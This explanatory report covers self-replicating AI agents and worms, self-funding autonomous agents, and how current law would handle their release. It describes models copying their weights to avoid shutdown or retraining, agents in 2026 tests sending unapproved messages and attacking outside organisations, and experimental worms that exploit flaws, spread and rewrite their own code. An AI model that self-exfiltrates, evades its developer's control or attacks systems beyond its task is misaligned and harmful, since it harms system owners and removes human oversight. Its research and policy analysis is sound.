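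The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. After one prompt, an agent on a machine in Canada spread in turn to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes and needed no further human help, although the researchers had set up each machine to point to the next. In repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B, where they saved and restored each stage, the success rate was 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third, excluding refusals.

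An agent that succeeds in only 6% of its attempts to replicate could still spread if nobody noticed. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a figure from the security firm Mandiant that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. In ten days, an agent that made one attempt an hour would make 240 attempts and produce about 14 copies of itself.

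A self-replicating agent would need a steady supply of suitable targets, each with an expensive graphics chip, enough free storage and a flaw the agent could exploit. The Palisade researchers think that finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this, since their agents had the target's address from the start. Defenders might also notice an agent taking over a graphics chip sooner than they would notice a typical intrusion, especially if it copies the larger model's 119 gigabytes of files, although large transfers are routine at companies that work on AI.

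### A worm that devises its own attacks

Most machines on an office network lack a chip suitable for running a language model. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that works around this, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026). The worm runs its model on infected machines that have suitable chips. Copies on weaker machines, such as ordinary workstations and internet-connected devices, send their queries to the machines running the model.

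Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks. The Toronto worm examined each machine for possible weaknesses and devised an attack to exploit them. If the attack failed, it revised its assessment of the weaknesses. It used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one chip, inside a program that gave the model relevant information and kept a record of what it had already tried.

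In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm into a sealed network of 33 virtual machines and left it alone for seven days. On average it correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines, and installed itself on 20.4, about 62% of the network. In two runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In most of the failures, the model had chosen a reasonable attack but made mistakes in the code. The worm spread anyway because other copies tried again, and the copies shared the passwords they found. Once it controlled a machine, it installed itself 88% of the time, with the help of tools the researchers had written for this purpose.

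Installing security fixes quickly may also give less protection against a worm of this kind. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm could read published information about these flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A company that needs several weeks to test and install a fix would be exposed during that time, even if the worm never discovered a previously unknown flaw.

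The network conditions greatly helped the worm. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, and every machine could reach every other. There was no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody was trying to remove the worm. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a well-maintained network, or survive there while defenders watched for it.

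In the main runs, the worm also never had to install the language model on a captured machine. All its copies used a shared pool of graphics chips, which let the researchers run several experiments at once. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm completed the full installation, including the model, in 22 of 32 attempts.

But the researchers also made choices that limited the worm. They gave it no tools for hiding and did not tell it to cover its tracks, because they did not want to produce something a criminal could use. An attacker might do both, and could choose a more capable model. So if we lower the Toronto figures to account for the missing defenders, we should also allow for an attacker who tries harder.

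The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target. A competent security team could do a lot in that time, though faster chips and better models will shorten it. At first, the number of infected machines rose roughly linearly. Growth would have been exponential if every copy had kept producing new copies at a steady rate, so the average copy must have produced new copies more slowly as the number of copies rose. This may be because few easy targets remained. The network had only 33 machines, too few to show how the worm would spread through a much larger one.

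### Whether the copies could adapt

Defenders would respond to an outbreak, so it matters whether later copies could improve on the first. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that an agent that copies its weights file exactly does not evolve, because natural selection needs inherited differences. Hintze therefore built small language models that each write a short program, and running the program trains a new model to write the same program. The new model sometimes makes errors, and later generations inherit any error that does not stop them from reproducing.

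In the simplest version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error was fatal. With a program that tolerated more errors, later generations inherited the harmless ones, and in further experiments selection improved the models. But these models had at most about 1.2 million parameters, while the Qwen models in the Palisade experiments had tens of billions or more. When Hintze tried to make a real language model teach its offspring, the offspring acquired only part of the parent's knowledge after days of computing. Hintze concludes that reproduction by teaching is currently not feasible for large models, and that a current model's size would make its covert spread easy to detect.

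An agent can change even while its weights stay the same. The Toronto worm rewrote its own code several times after failing to take over a machine or install a copy. Guan and colleagues therefore did not treat the worm's logs as reliable evidence, and put all their containment measures outside the machines it could control. Such changes might help a copy get past a particular defence, but they might also break the copy, and nobody has shown that a lineage of agents becomes harder to remove over many generations.

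### An agent that earns its keep

An agent that pays for its computers may avoid the attention that breaking into machines is likely to attract. Qu and colleagues call an agent that covers its own costs a "self-sovereign agent" and describe four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor supplies the money and computers. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but depends on one host, which can shut it down. At the third, it can keep copies running on several hosts, and at the fourth, it can also change its methods when conditions change.

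To reach the second level, an agent has to earn at least as much as it spends on running its model, other services, server rental, transaction fees and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that reportedly wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The Palisade researchers put the rent for one suitable graphics chip at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. At the higher price, the blogging agent would have lost money. At the lower price, and with no other costs, it would have had $32 left and needed more than five such weeks to save one week's rent for a copy.

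A population of agents that each took five weeks to add a copy would shrink if hosting companies shut them down in less than five weeks on average. An agent could earn more through fraud, as METR assumed, but victims and banks would then have a reason to look for it.

Qu and colleagues think self-sovereign agents could appear soon, but see several barriers. In the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, a leading agent completed only 2.5% to an acceptable standard. This figure predates the models of 2026, so it probably understates what agents can do now. Researchers also lack a good test that measures an agent's earnings and costs together. Over a long job, small early errors can build up until the work is useless, and an agent that modifies itself may lose abilities. Qu and colleagues do not expect larger models alone to remove these barriers.

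The idea also depends on sellers accepting cryptocurrency. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that cryptocurrency is still not widely used for payments. They list unstoppable autonomous agents among the possible dangers of combining AI and crypto, but say that researchers don't yet know which of these dangers are realistic.

The first such agents may be easier to stop than later ones. A developer who wants to profit from them has a reason to have all the copies share one wallet, or to have each copy pay part of its surplus into a wallet the developer controls. Qu and colleagues expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent agents. Anyone who could empty a shared wallet could stop all the copies from paying their bills. Separate wallets would remove that weakness, but a court could still pursue a developer who took a share of the income.

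### What agents have done without instructions

A criminal who deliberately released an agent would tell it to spread, so that risk depends only on whether agents can. The risk of an accident also depends on whether agents would try to spread without being told to. By late 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no model spontaneously attempt to copy itself.

Researchers have provoked such attempts, however. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system discovered a planned shutdown while doing unrelated work and copied itself to another machine without explicit instruction. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with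 0.5% in a control condition. Researchers designed these situations to bring out the behaviour, so the percentages do not indicate how often it would occur in ordinary use.

In 2026, AI agents caused security incidents during tests that were not designed to provoke such behaviour. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages without approval during a July evaluation, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

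In September the UK institute reported on simulated pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run with the company's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in about 29% of runs, compared with about 6% for an earlier OpenAI model.

These incidents are strong evidence that agents can cross boundaries their developers meant to enforce, and can do so in large numbers. They are much weaker evidence that agents can survive on their own, because none of the disclosures describes an agent that took its own weights, installed them on an outside machine and kept itself running there. When an agent attacks another company's computers, its developer can still switch off the model behind it. On the public evidence, no AI agent has yet sustained itself outside its developer's infrastructure.

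### Measuring R against working defences

Experiments so far have measured success rates and counted infected machines. Whether an outbreak would last depends on the reproduction number, R, in actively defended networks, and nobody has published a measurement of R in such networks for an AI agent.

The Toronto results suggest how quickly defenders would have to remove copies of a worm. If 44% of attempts gain control of a machine and 88% of those lead to a working copy, about 39% of attempts produce a copy, or one copy per 2.6 attempts. But every machine in that test had a flaw. If only one machine in 20 had a flaw that the worm could exploit, and the worm could not tell which, it would need about 52 attempts for each new copy. Defenders would then keep R below 1 if they removed the average copy before it had made 52 attempts. A worm would need fewer attempts if it used a stronger model or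 could quickly recognise vulnerable machines.

Researchers could measure R directly by releasing such a worm into a large sealed network. The network would need a realistic mix of patched and unpatched machines, ordinary security software, and a team trying to find and remove the copies. The worm would have to be free to hide, or the test would make defence look too easy. Researchers would follow each copy from installation to removal and count the new copies it makes. They would have to focus on the early generations, because a worm that runs out of machines in a small network will seem to have stopped by itself.

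If the number of successors per copy varied no more than chance would produce, following about 100 copies would be enough to tell an R of 0.7 or 1.3 from an R of 1. Telling 0.95 from 1 would take about 1,600 copies. In practice, both samples would probably need to be larger, because a few copies would land on well-connected machines and produce far more successors than the rest.

Even if a model cannot keep R above 1 this year, its successor may be able to. Researchers would therefore need to measure R again for each major open-weight model before its developer published the weights.

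## What existing law already forbids

Governments need a new prohibition on releasing self-spreading agents only if existing law doesn't cover some of the releases that worry them. Britain suggested a way to decide such questions in 2026, when other governments were proposing new international computer crimes. It wanted negotiators to establish first whether the UN Cybercrime Convention is insufficient, and then whether other international rules leave a real gap, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026).

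Biosafety treaties cover engineered living organisms but not software. Computer-crime laws are the most relevant rules for software, and an early test of them involved a computer worm.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on 2 November 1988. Some accounts say he wanted to measure the internet. *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), the federal appeals court ruling in his case, says he wanted to show how poor network security was. He released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide where it came from. The worm got into machines by exploiting flaws in two common programs, using a feature that let trusted users move between machines without a password, and guessing passwords.

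Morris meant the worm to spread widely without disrupting anyone's work. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and attract attention, so the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy and normally moved on if it did. But administrators could have kept the worm out by programming clean machines to report that they already had a copy, so Morris made it install itself anyway every seventh time it got that response.

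Morris badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would contact the same machine. A machine contacted 70 times in an hour would gain about ten more copies, which would then start contacting other machines. Shutting a machine down killed the copies on it, but people typically did so only every week or two.

The worm crashed or froze machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is a rough guess. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later recalled that someone had estimated the internet at 60,000 computers and supposed that the worm had infected a tenth of them. Dealing with it cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

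A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. The 1986 version applied to anyone who "intentionally" accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby damaged information or prevented its use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. He could cite a Senate report that described the offence as aimed at people who intentionally damage data.

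The Second Circuit rejected this argument mainly because of how Congress had rewritten the law. The 1984 version used "knowingly" twice, before the phrase about access and again before the phrase about damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the phrase about access. The judges concluded that Congress wanted to protect people who access someone else's computer by accident, and that someone who broke in on purpose was guilty even if he never meant to do any damage.

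Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorisation, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could lawfully send mail to other machines on the network. The judges replied that he had used a hole in the mail program to enter machines where he had no account, instead of using the program to send mail. His sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050 stood.

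The ruling makes it fairly easy to convict someone who releases an ordinary worm, since a worm has to break into machines to spread. But an agent can spread without a break-in by renting the machines it runs on.

### What prosecutors have to prove today

Congress has since divided the offence into three, graded by state of mind. Someone who knowingly transmits a program and intends it to cause damage can usually get up to ten years in prison for a first offence, if the consequences are serious enough. The maximum rises to 20 years if they recklessly cause serious injury this way, and to life if they recklessly cause a death. Someone who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage can get up to five years. If they weren't reckless about the damage, the maximum for a first offence is one year. A jury could still convict Morris, but perhaps only of the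 least serious of these crimes.

The act defines "damage" to include any impairment to the availability of a system, so slowing a machine down is enough. Damage to ten or more computers within a year counts as a serious consequence, and a successful worm would reach that number within minutes. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so the police can act before someone releases an intentionally destructive worm.

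All three offences require the defendant to have intended either the damage or the unauthorised access, so someone who intended neither has committed none of them, however much damage follows. Berris (2020), in a report for the US Congress, counts seven kinds of conduct that the CFAA prohibits, including computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and extortion. Putting a copy of a program on a machine with the machine owner's permission is not among them. The act also bars civil suits under it for negligently designed software, so victims must rely on ordinary tort law.

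Britain has an offence that comes closer to covering dangerous releases. In 2015 Parliament added section 3ZA to the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Prosecutors have to prove four things:

- The defendant did an unauthorised act in relation to a computer.
- The defendant knew that the act was unauthorised.
- The act caused serious damage to human welfare, the environment, an economy or national security, or created a significant risk of it.
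- The defendant intended such damage or was reckless about it.

The usual maximum sentence is 14 years, but it rises to life if the act causes or risks serious damage to national security, or serious harm through death, illness or injury. The damage can be in any country.

Section 3ZA requires only a significant risk of serious damage, so prosecutors could use it against someone who released a worm even if defenders stopped the worm before it caused any. Recklessness about the damage is enough, but the defendant must know that the act was unauthorised. Under the statute, an act is authorised if someone who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide the matter consents to it. A hosting company that rents out a server normally consents to its customer running software there.

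### Crimes of making a harmful program

Making or supplying a harmful program can also be an offence, even before anyone releases it. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a 2001 Council of Europe treaty with about 80 parties. Article 6 requires them to punish anyone who produces or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for crimes such as illegal access or damaging data, if that person intends it to be used for such a crime. The article exempts authorised security testing. The Council of Europe has issued guidance on how the convention applies to botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and new forms of malware.

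Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime would cover a programmer who writes a data-wiping worm for a criminal gang. It probably wouldn't cover someone who publishes a general-purpose AI model, because breaking into computers isn't the model's primary purpose. Countries that join the convention can also opt out of much of Article 6. The United States reserved the right not to apply it to programs designed primarily to damage data or disrupt systems, and has no general federal law against writing them.

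Section 3A of the British act is broader in one respect, because it punishes someone who supplies a program or data "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking, even if the supplier doesn't want that. On a literal reading, a developer who published a model's weights while expecting criminals to hack with them might be guilty. Prosecutors would probably hesitate to bring such a case over a product with many lawful uses. The maximum sentence is only two years.

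In 2011 Japan made it a crime to create or supply a program that gives computers improper commands against their users' intentions. The maker must intend the program to run on other people's computers and lack a legitimate reason. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and the offense doesn't require anyone to have run the program. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man who had used AI chatbots to help him write a program for encrypting victims' files, although the police had found no damage from it.

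Japan's experience also shows that a law that acts this early can be used too widely. In 2019 police took action against a 13-year-old girl for posting a link to a web page with a pop-up that kept coming back. Prosecutors also charged a web designer whose site used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency without asking them. The Tokyo High Court convicted him, but the Supreme Court acquitted him in 2022. The court ruled that the program acted against users' intentions but wasn't improper, partly because it had little effect on their machines.

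Switzerland has punished people since 1995 for making or supplying programs that they know, or must assume, somebody will use to damage data without authority. Publishing instructions for making such programs is also a crime. "Must assume" is easier to prove than the intent in Article 6. It also becomes easier to prove as accidents accumulate, because a developer who has read about similar programs destroying data can hardly claim to have expected anything else.

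The Japanese and Swiss offences show that a criminal law can apply before release without a permit system. But each depends on the program doing something bad to the computer or data it reaches. Neither covers a program merely because nobody could stop it from spreading.

### The UN convention and the proposals to extend it

The United Nations adopted its own Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It has articles on illegal access, interference with data and systems, and misuse of devices, the last of which resembles Article 6 of the Budapest Convention. Countries can sign the treaty until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. The United Nations says it will take effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification.

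Reaching 40 ratifications may take a long time. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed but only three had ratified, and the United States had done neither. The three ratifications took a little over 13 months. At that pace, 40 would take about 15 years, though countries may move faster once their legislatures have finished the preparatory work.

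The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. When Azerbaijan signed the treaty in October 2025, it made a reservation about the misuse of devices. It will treat minor cases of making or distributing hacking programs as lesser violations and impose criminal liability only when serious harm results. Azerbaijan has therefore largely given up the main advantage of making it an offence to create harmful programs, which is that the law can apply before harm occurs.

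Some governments already want a supplementary treaty. Anjum and Abdalla describe a Chinese proposal to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. The proposal could also make companies that provide payment or technical services liable if they should have known that criminals were using them. Russia's proposal lists many offences, including the criminal use of AI. The European Union wants evidence of a gap first, and New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new treaty obligations. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate.

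Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention is technology-neutral, so using AI to commit a crime doesn't make it a new kind of crime. This is true of an AI worm that breaks into machines, which would violate the same laws as the Morris worm. Russia's draft has a catch-all for other intentional, unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. Even this would not cover a lawful release that later caused damage the releaser didn't intend.

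### Duties that bind governments

Customary international law consists of rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, even without a treaty. One such rule requires states to take care that activities on their territory don't cause serious harm in other countries. It goes back to a dispute over a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let fumes from its territory cause such damage in another country when the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is "clear and convincing".

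The duty has since become more preventive. In 2010 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a state must assess the environmental effects of a risky industrial project before it goes ahead. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission adopted articles under which a state would require prior authorisation for any activity that risks significant harm across borders. The articles are influential but not a treaty. A government that let somebody release a gene drive next to a border without any assessment would probably violate the customary duty, even if the drive happened not to cross.

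What this duty requires for software is much less clear. The commission's articles concern harm through physical consequences, which fits a mosquito better than a computer program. In 1949 the ICJ also held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The 2017 *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on international law and cyber operations, reports that most of its legal experts thought this obliges a government to stop a seriously harmful operation that it knows about, but not to monitor networks or prevent operations in general. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty of this kind.

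Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has more than 110 parties, requires states exploring space to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds and adverse changes on Earth from extraterrestrial matter they bring back. Article VI requires governments to authorise and continually supervise private activities in space. Governments accepted these duties without knowing whether Mars had life to protect, because microbes from a dirty spacecraft could spread there before anyone found out.

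The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to avoid harmful contamination of the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it doesn't define the term. An international scientific committee supplies the detail in a policy that isn't legally binding. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive drying out. An American foundation had put them aboard without telling the spacecraft's operators. The tardigrades almost certainly can't reproduce there, but the episode shows that a private group can avoid the government supervision the treaty requires by not disclosing what it sends. The treaty doesn't apply to computer networks on Earth, but it is a useful precedent because governments agreed to prevent an irreversible release before anyone had proved that it would do harm.

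### Code that nobody owns

A court can also find that a legal power doesn't extend to a program because nobody owns it, as the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi did in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* in November 2024. The case was about Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes different people's cryptocurrency together so that outsiders can't easily trace a payment. Six users sued after the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022. The department said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including hundreds of millions that North Korean hackers had stolen.

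The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. But in 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash permanently gave up their power to change or delete its main programs. The programs run on many computers at once, and Allen and colleagues explain that blockchains are designed to stay available even if hostile participants control some of those computers.

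The judges held that something is property only if somebody can own it, which normally includes being able to keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of these programs. North Korean hackers could go on using them despite the sanctions, so the order mainly affected people who obeyed American law. The judges acknowledged that the Treasury had a legitimate concern, but said that updating the 1977 law was up to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

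The ruling interprets one statute, and Congress could write another that doesn't depend on ownership. The ruling also didn't protect the people who built Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it couldn't agree on two more serious charges. The programs kept running after his conviction.

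An agent on rented servers would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash, because every server has an owner who can delete the copy on it. However, the US government could freeze the agent's money under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 only if it showed that a foreign person had an interest in the money.

### One scenario under every rule

Suppose a programmer gives an agent some cryptocurrency and tells it to earn money and expand when it can afford to. (Nobody has shown that an agent could support itself for long in this way.) The agent finds paid work, rents servers on ordinary terms, pays its bills and installs copies of itself with several hosting companies. The programmer loses track of it. A year later, one copy is working for a foreign hospital, tidying its records. It deletes thousands of them by mistake, and some patients get the wrong treatment, though nobody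 intended any of this.

| Rule | Who is bound | Triggering act | Mental state | Can it apply before release? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | People and companies | Sending damaging code, or unauthorised access that leads to damage | Intent to damage, or intent to gain the access | Only to attempts and conspiracies | No offence |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3ZA | People and companies with a link to the UK | Unauthorised act that causes or risks serious damage | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about damage | Only to attempts and conspiracies | No offence, because the hosts and the hospital consented |
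| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Member states, which must pass criminal laws | Making or supplying a program designed mainly for computer crime | Intent that someone commit such a crime with it | Yes | No offence |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, Article 11 | Nobody until it takes effect, then member states | Much the same as Article 6 | Intent | Yes, once it is in force | No offence |
| Japanese Penal Code | People | Making or supplying a program that improperly acts against users' intentions | Purpose of running it on others' computers | Yes | Probably no offence |
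| Swiss Criminal Code | People | Making or supplying a program for damaging data | Knowing, or having to assume, that someone will use it this way | Yes | Probably no offence |
| Customary duty to prevent harm | States | Failing to take care over a risk of serious cross-border harm | No intent, but the state knew or should have known of the risk | Yes | Possible breach by the programmer's state, though its application to software is disputed |
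| Outer Space Treaty, Article IX | Member states | Contaminating space or the Earth through space exploration | None stated | Yes | Does not apply |
| US sanctions law, as in *Van Loon* | People under US jurisdiction | Dealing in property that the government has blocked | None for civil penalties | No | Reaches money with a foreign owner, but not ownerless code |

The criminal laws don't cover the programmer, mainly because the agent had permission to use every server. A hosting company could forbid self-copying agents in its terms, but breaking a contract is not usually a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) narrowly, partly because a broad reading could make criminals of millions of people who break the rules on their work computers.

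The missing intent would still protect the programmer if a copy did something plainly illegal, such as breaking into the hospital's network on its own initiative. Morris was guilty because he intended the break-ins. The agent couldn't be prosecuted either. *Law-Following AI* explains that the law addresses its commands to humans, so an AI agent can't break the law any more than an animal can. The article proposes giving AI agents legal duties of their own and requiring developers to design agents that obey them. People might have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it in high-stakes settings, especially government. These rules could prevent the break-in but not the spread, because a law-abiding agent could copy itself without limit while copying remained legal.

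After the programmer loses track of the agent, nobody is clearly responsible for it. The hospital could still sue the programmer if it could find him. The hosting companies could delete their copies, but each would know only about its own customers and have little reason to investigate one who pays on time. China's proposal would make service providers liable for ignoring crime, but even a law like that would not help, because there would be no crime for them to notice.

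Before the harm occurred, the programmer also had no duty to test the agent, register it, keep a way of shutting it down or tell anyone he had released it. Recent AI statutes put some duties of this kind on the largest developers, but they usually don't cover an individual using a published model. If the police had learned of the release on the first day, when there was one copy to delete, they would have had no offence to investigate.

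A new prohibition would add little against someone who releases a worm to wreck hospitals, since that person could already go to prison for life under British law, and under American law if patients died. It would matter most for a careless person whose agent spreads with the permission of everyone whose computers it uses. Britain and the European Union could fairly object that no such agent has yet caused serious harm, and that legislators should not create a crime for an imagined case. But a law passed after the first case could punish only later releases, and copies from the first might still be running.

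## Where the line would be drawn

A law that covered a careless programmer who releases a self-funding agent would have to define what it forbids. It could forbid releases likely to do a certain amount of harm, agents with a certain ability, agents that run too long without supervision, or releasing an agent nobody can stop. AI legislation has mostly used the first two criteria, and only to decide who must file plans and reports, not what anyone may release.

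### Four possible triggers

A harm threshold forbids releases that are likely to cause more than a stated amount of damage. It treats a worm, a virus and a published model alike, and it allows harmless releases. But someone has to forecast the damage, usually without a record of similar releases. The threshold also has to specify how probable the damage must be. A one in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths and a one in ten chance of 100 deaths both average ten deaths, and it isn't obvious whether a limit of 50 deaths should rule out either. An agent that has done little damage so far falls below the threshold even if nobody can remove it.

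A capability threshold forbids releasing anything that has a specified ability, such as copying itself to a new machine, whatever its developer intended. Researchers can test for the ability in confinement, but the tests can miss abilities that appear later, when users retrain a model or give it better tools. The threshold also covers much useful software, because any model that is good at installing programs may be able to install itself. It is nearly useless for living things, since all bacteria can reproduce.

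Legislators often use training computation as a proxy for a model's ability, because developers can calculate it in advance. The three American state laws on advanced AI apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, California's version covers about five to eight companies.

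Training compute is a poor guide to whether a model can replicate itself. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in the Palisade experiments, has 27 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. If Alibaba trained the model on 40 trillion tokens, it used about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, around a fifteenth of the American threshold of 10^26.

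A limit on autonomy, such as Osogami's limit on the number of actions in a row, requires a log of what the agent did and when a person intervened. The limit would cover any unattended agent, regardless of its abilities. It would not cover a published model, which does nothing until somebody runs it, or, arguably, a traditional worm, which makes no choices. It would also cover an agent working overnight on its owner's servers, even though the owner could stop it at any time.

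The last possible trigger is the release itself, which means putting an agent where nobody can stop it from spreading. Applying this trigger requires testing whether a method of stopping the agent works, which an applicant can often demonstrate in advance. It doesn't require a forecast of harm. On its own, the trigger is too broad, because it would also cover a harmless model or even a picture that can't be recalled once shared. It also misses accidental escapes unless the law treats them as releases.

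### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach or from their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which mainly refers to a model's flaws passing into products built on it. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A recital, which helps explain the law but creates no duties, mentions models "making copies of themselves" as a possible risk.

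A "serious incident" under the act is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "irreversible" here describes the damage. An agent that had spread beyond recall but had not yet hurt anyone would probably not count.

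Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and secure those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. It describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication among the possible causes. Companies that sign the code must assess the risk of loss of control. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

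That promise is the nearest thing in the European rules to a ban on release, but each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to fine developers and to make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power would work against a hosted model, but not against copies of published weights that people had already downloaded.

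### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user".

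The phrase "evading control" might not cover an agent whose user told it to earn money and expand, since that agent is doing what its user wanted. The requirement of a single incident could also be a problem. If 100,000 copies of an agent each cost somebody $20,000, a court would have to decide whether the $2 billion in losses came from one incident or 100,000.

California's SB 53 does not forbid any release on safety grounds. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft or escape of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the state might not learn of an escape until it had hurt someone. The maximum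 fine is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, in the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The escape of a model's weights was reportable even if no one was injured, provided it was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The state could seek injunctions and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The act also covered some smaller models that developers had trained on the output of larger ones.

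Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her objection was fair with respect to the ban, since the act did not explain how much risk was unreasonable. But the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban instead of making it more specific.

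The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, with the same figures for deaths and damage. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that.

The amended version is broader in one respect. The original act counted harm caused by another person only if, among other conditions, that person's conduct was a foreseeable and "probable consequence" of what the developer did. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendments dropped this test. Harm now counts if the model would materially contribute to it, which makes it easier to include crimes that strangers might commit with published weights.

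The one prohibition left in the amended act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so a developer that files it and pays its share can release any model. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, which over a year is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

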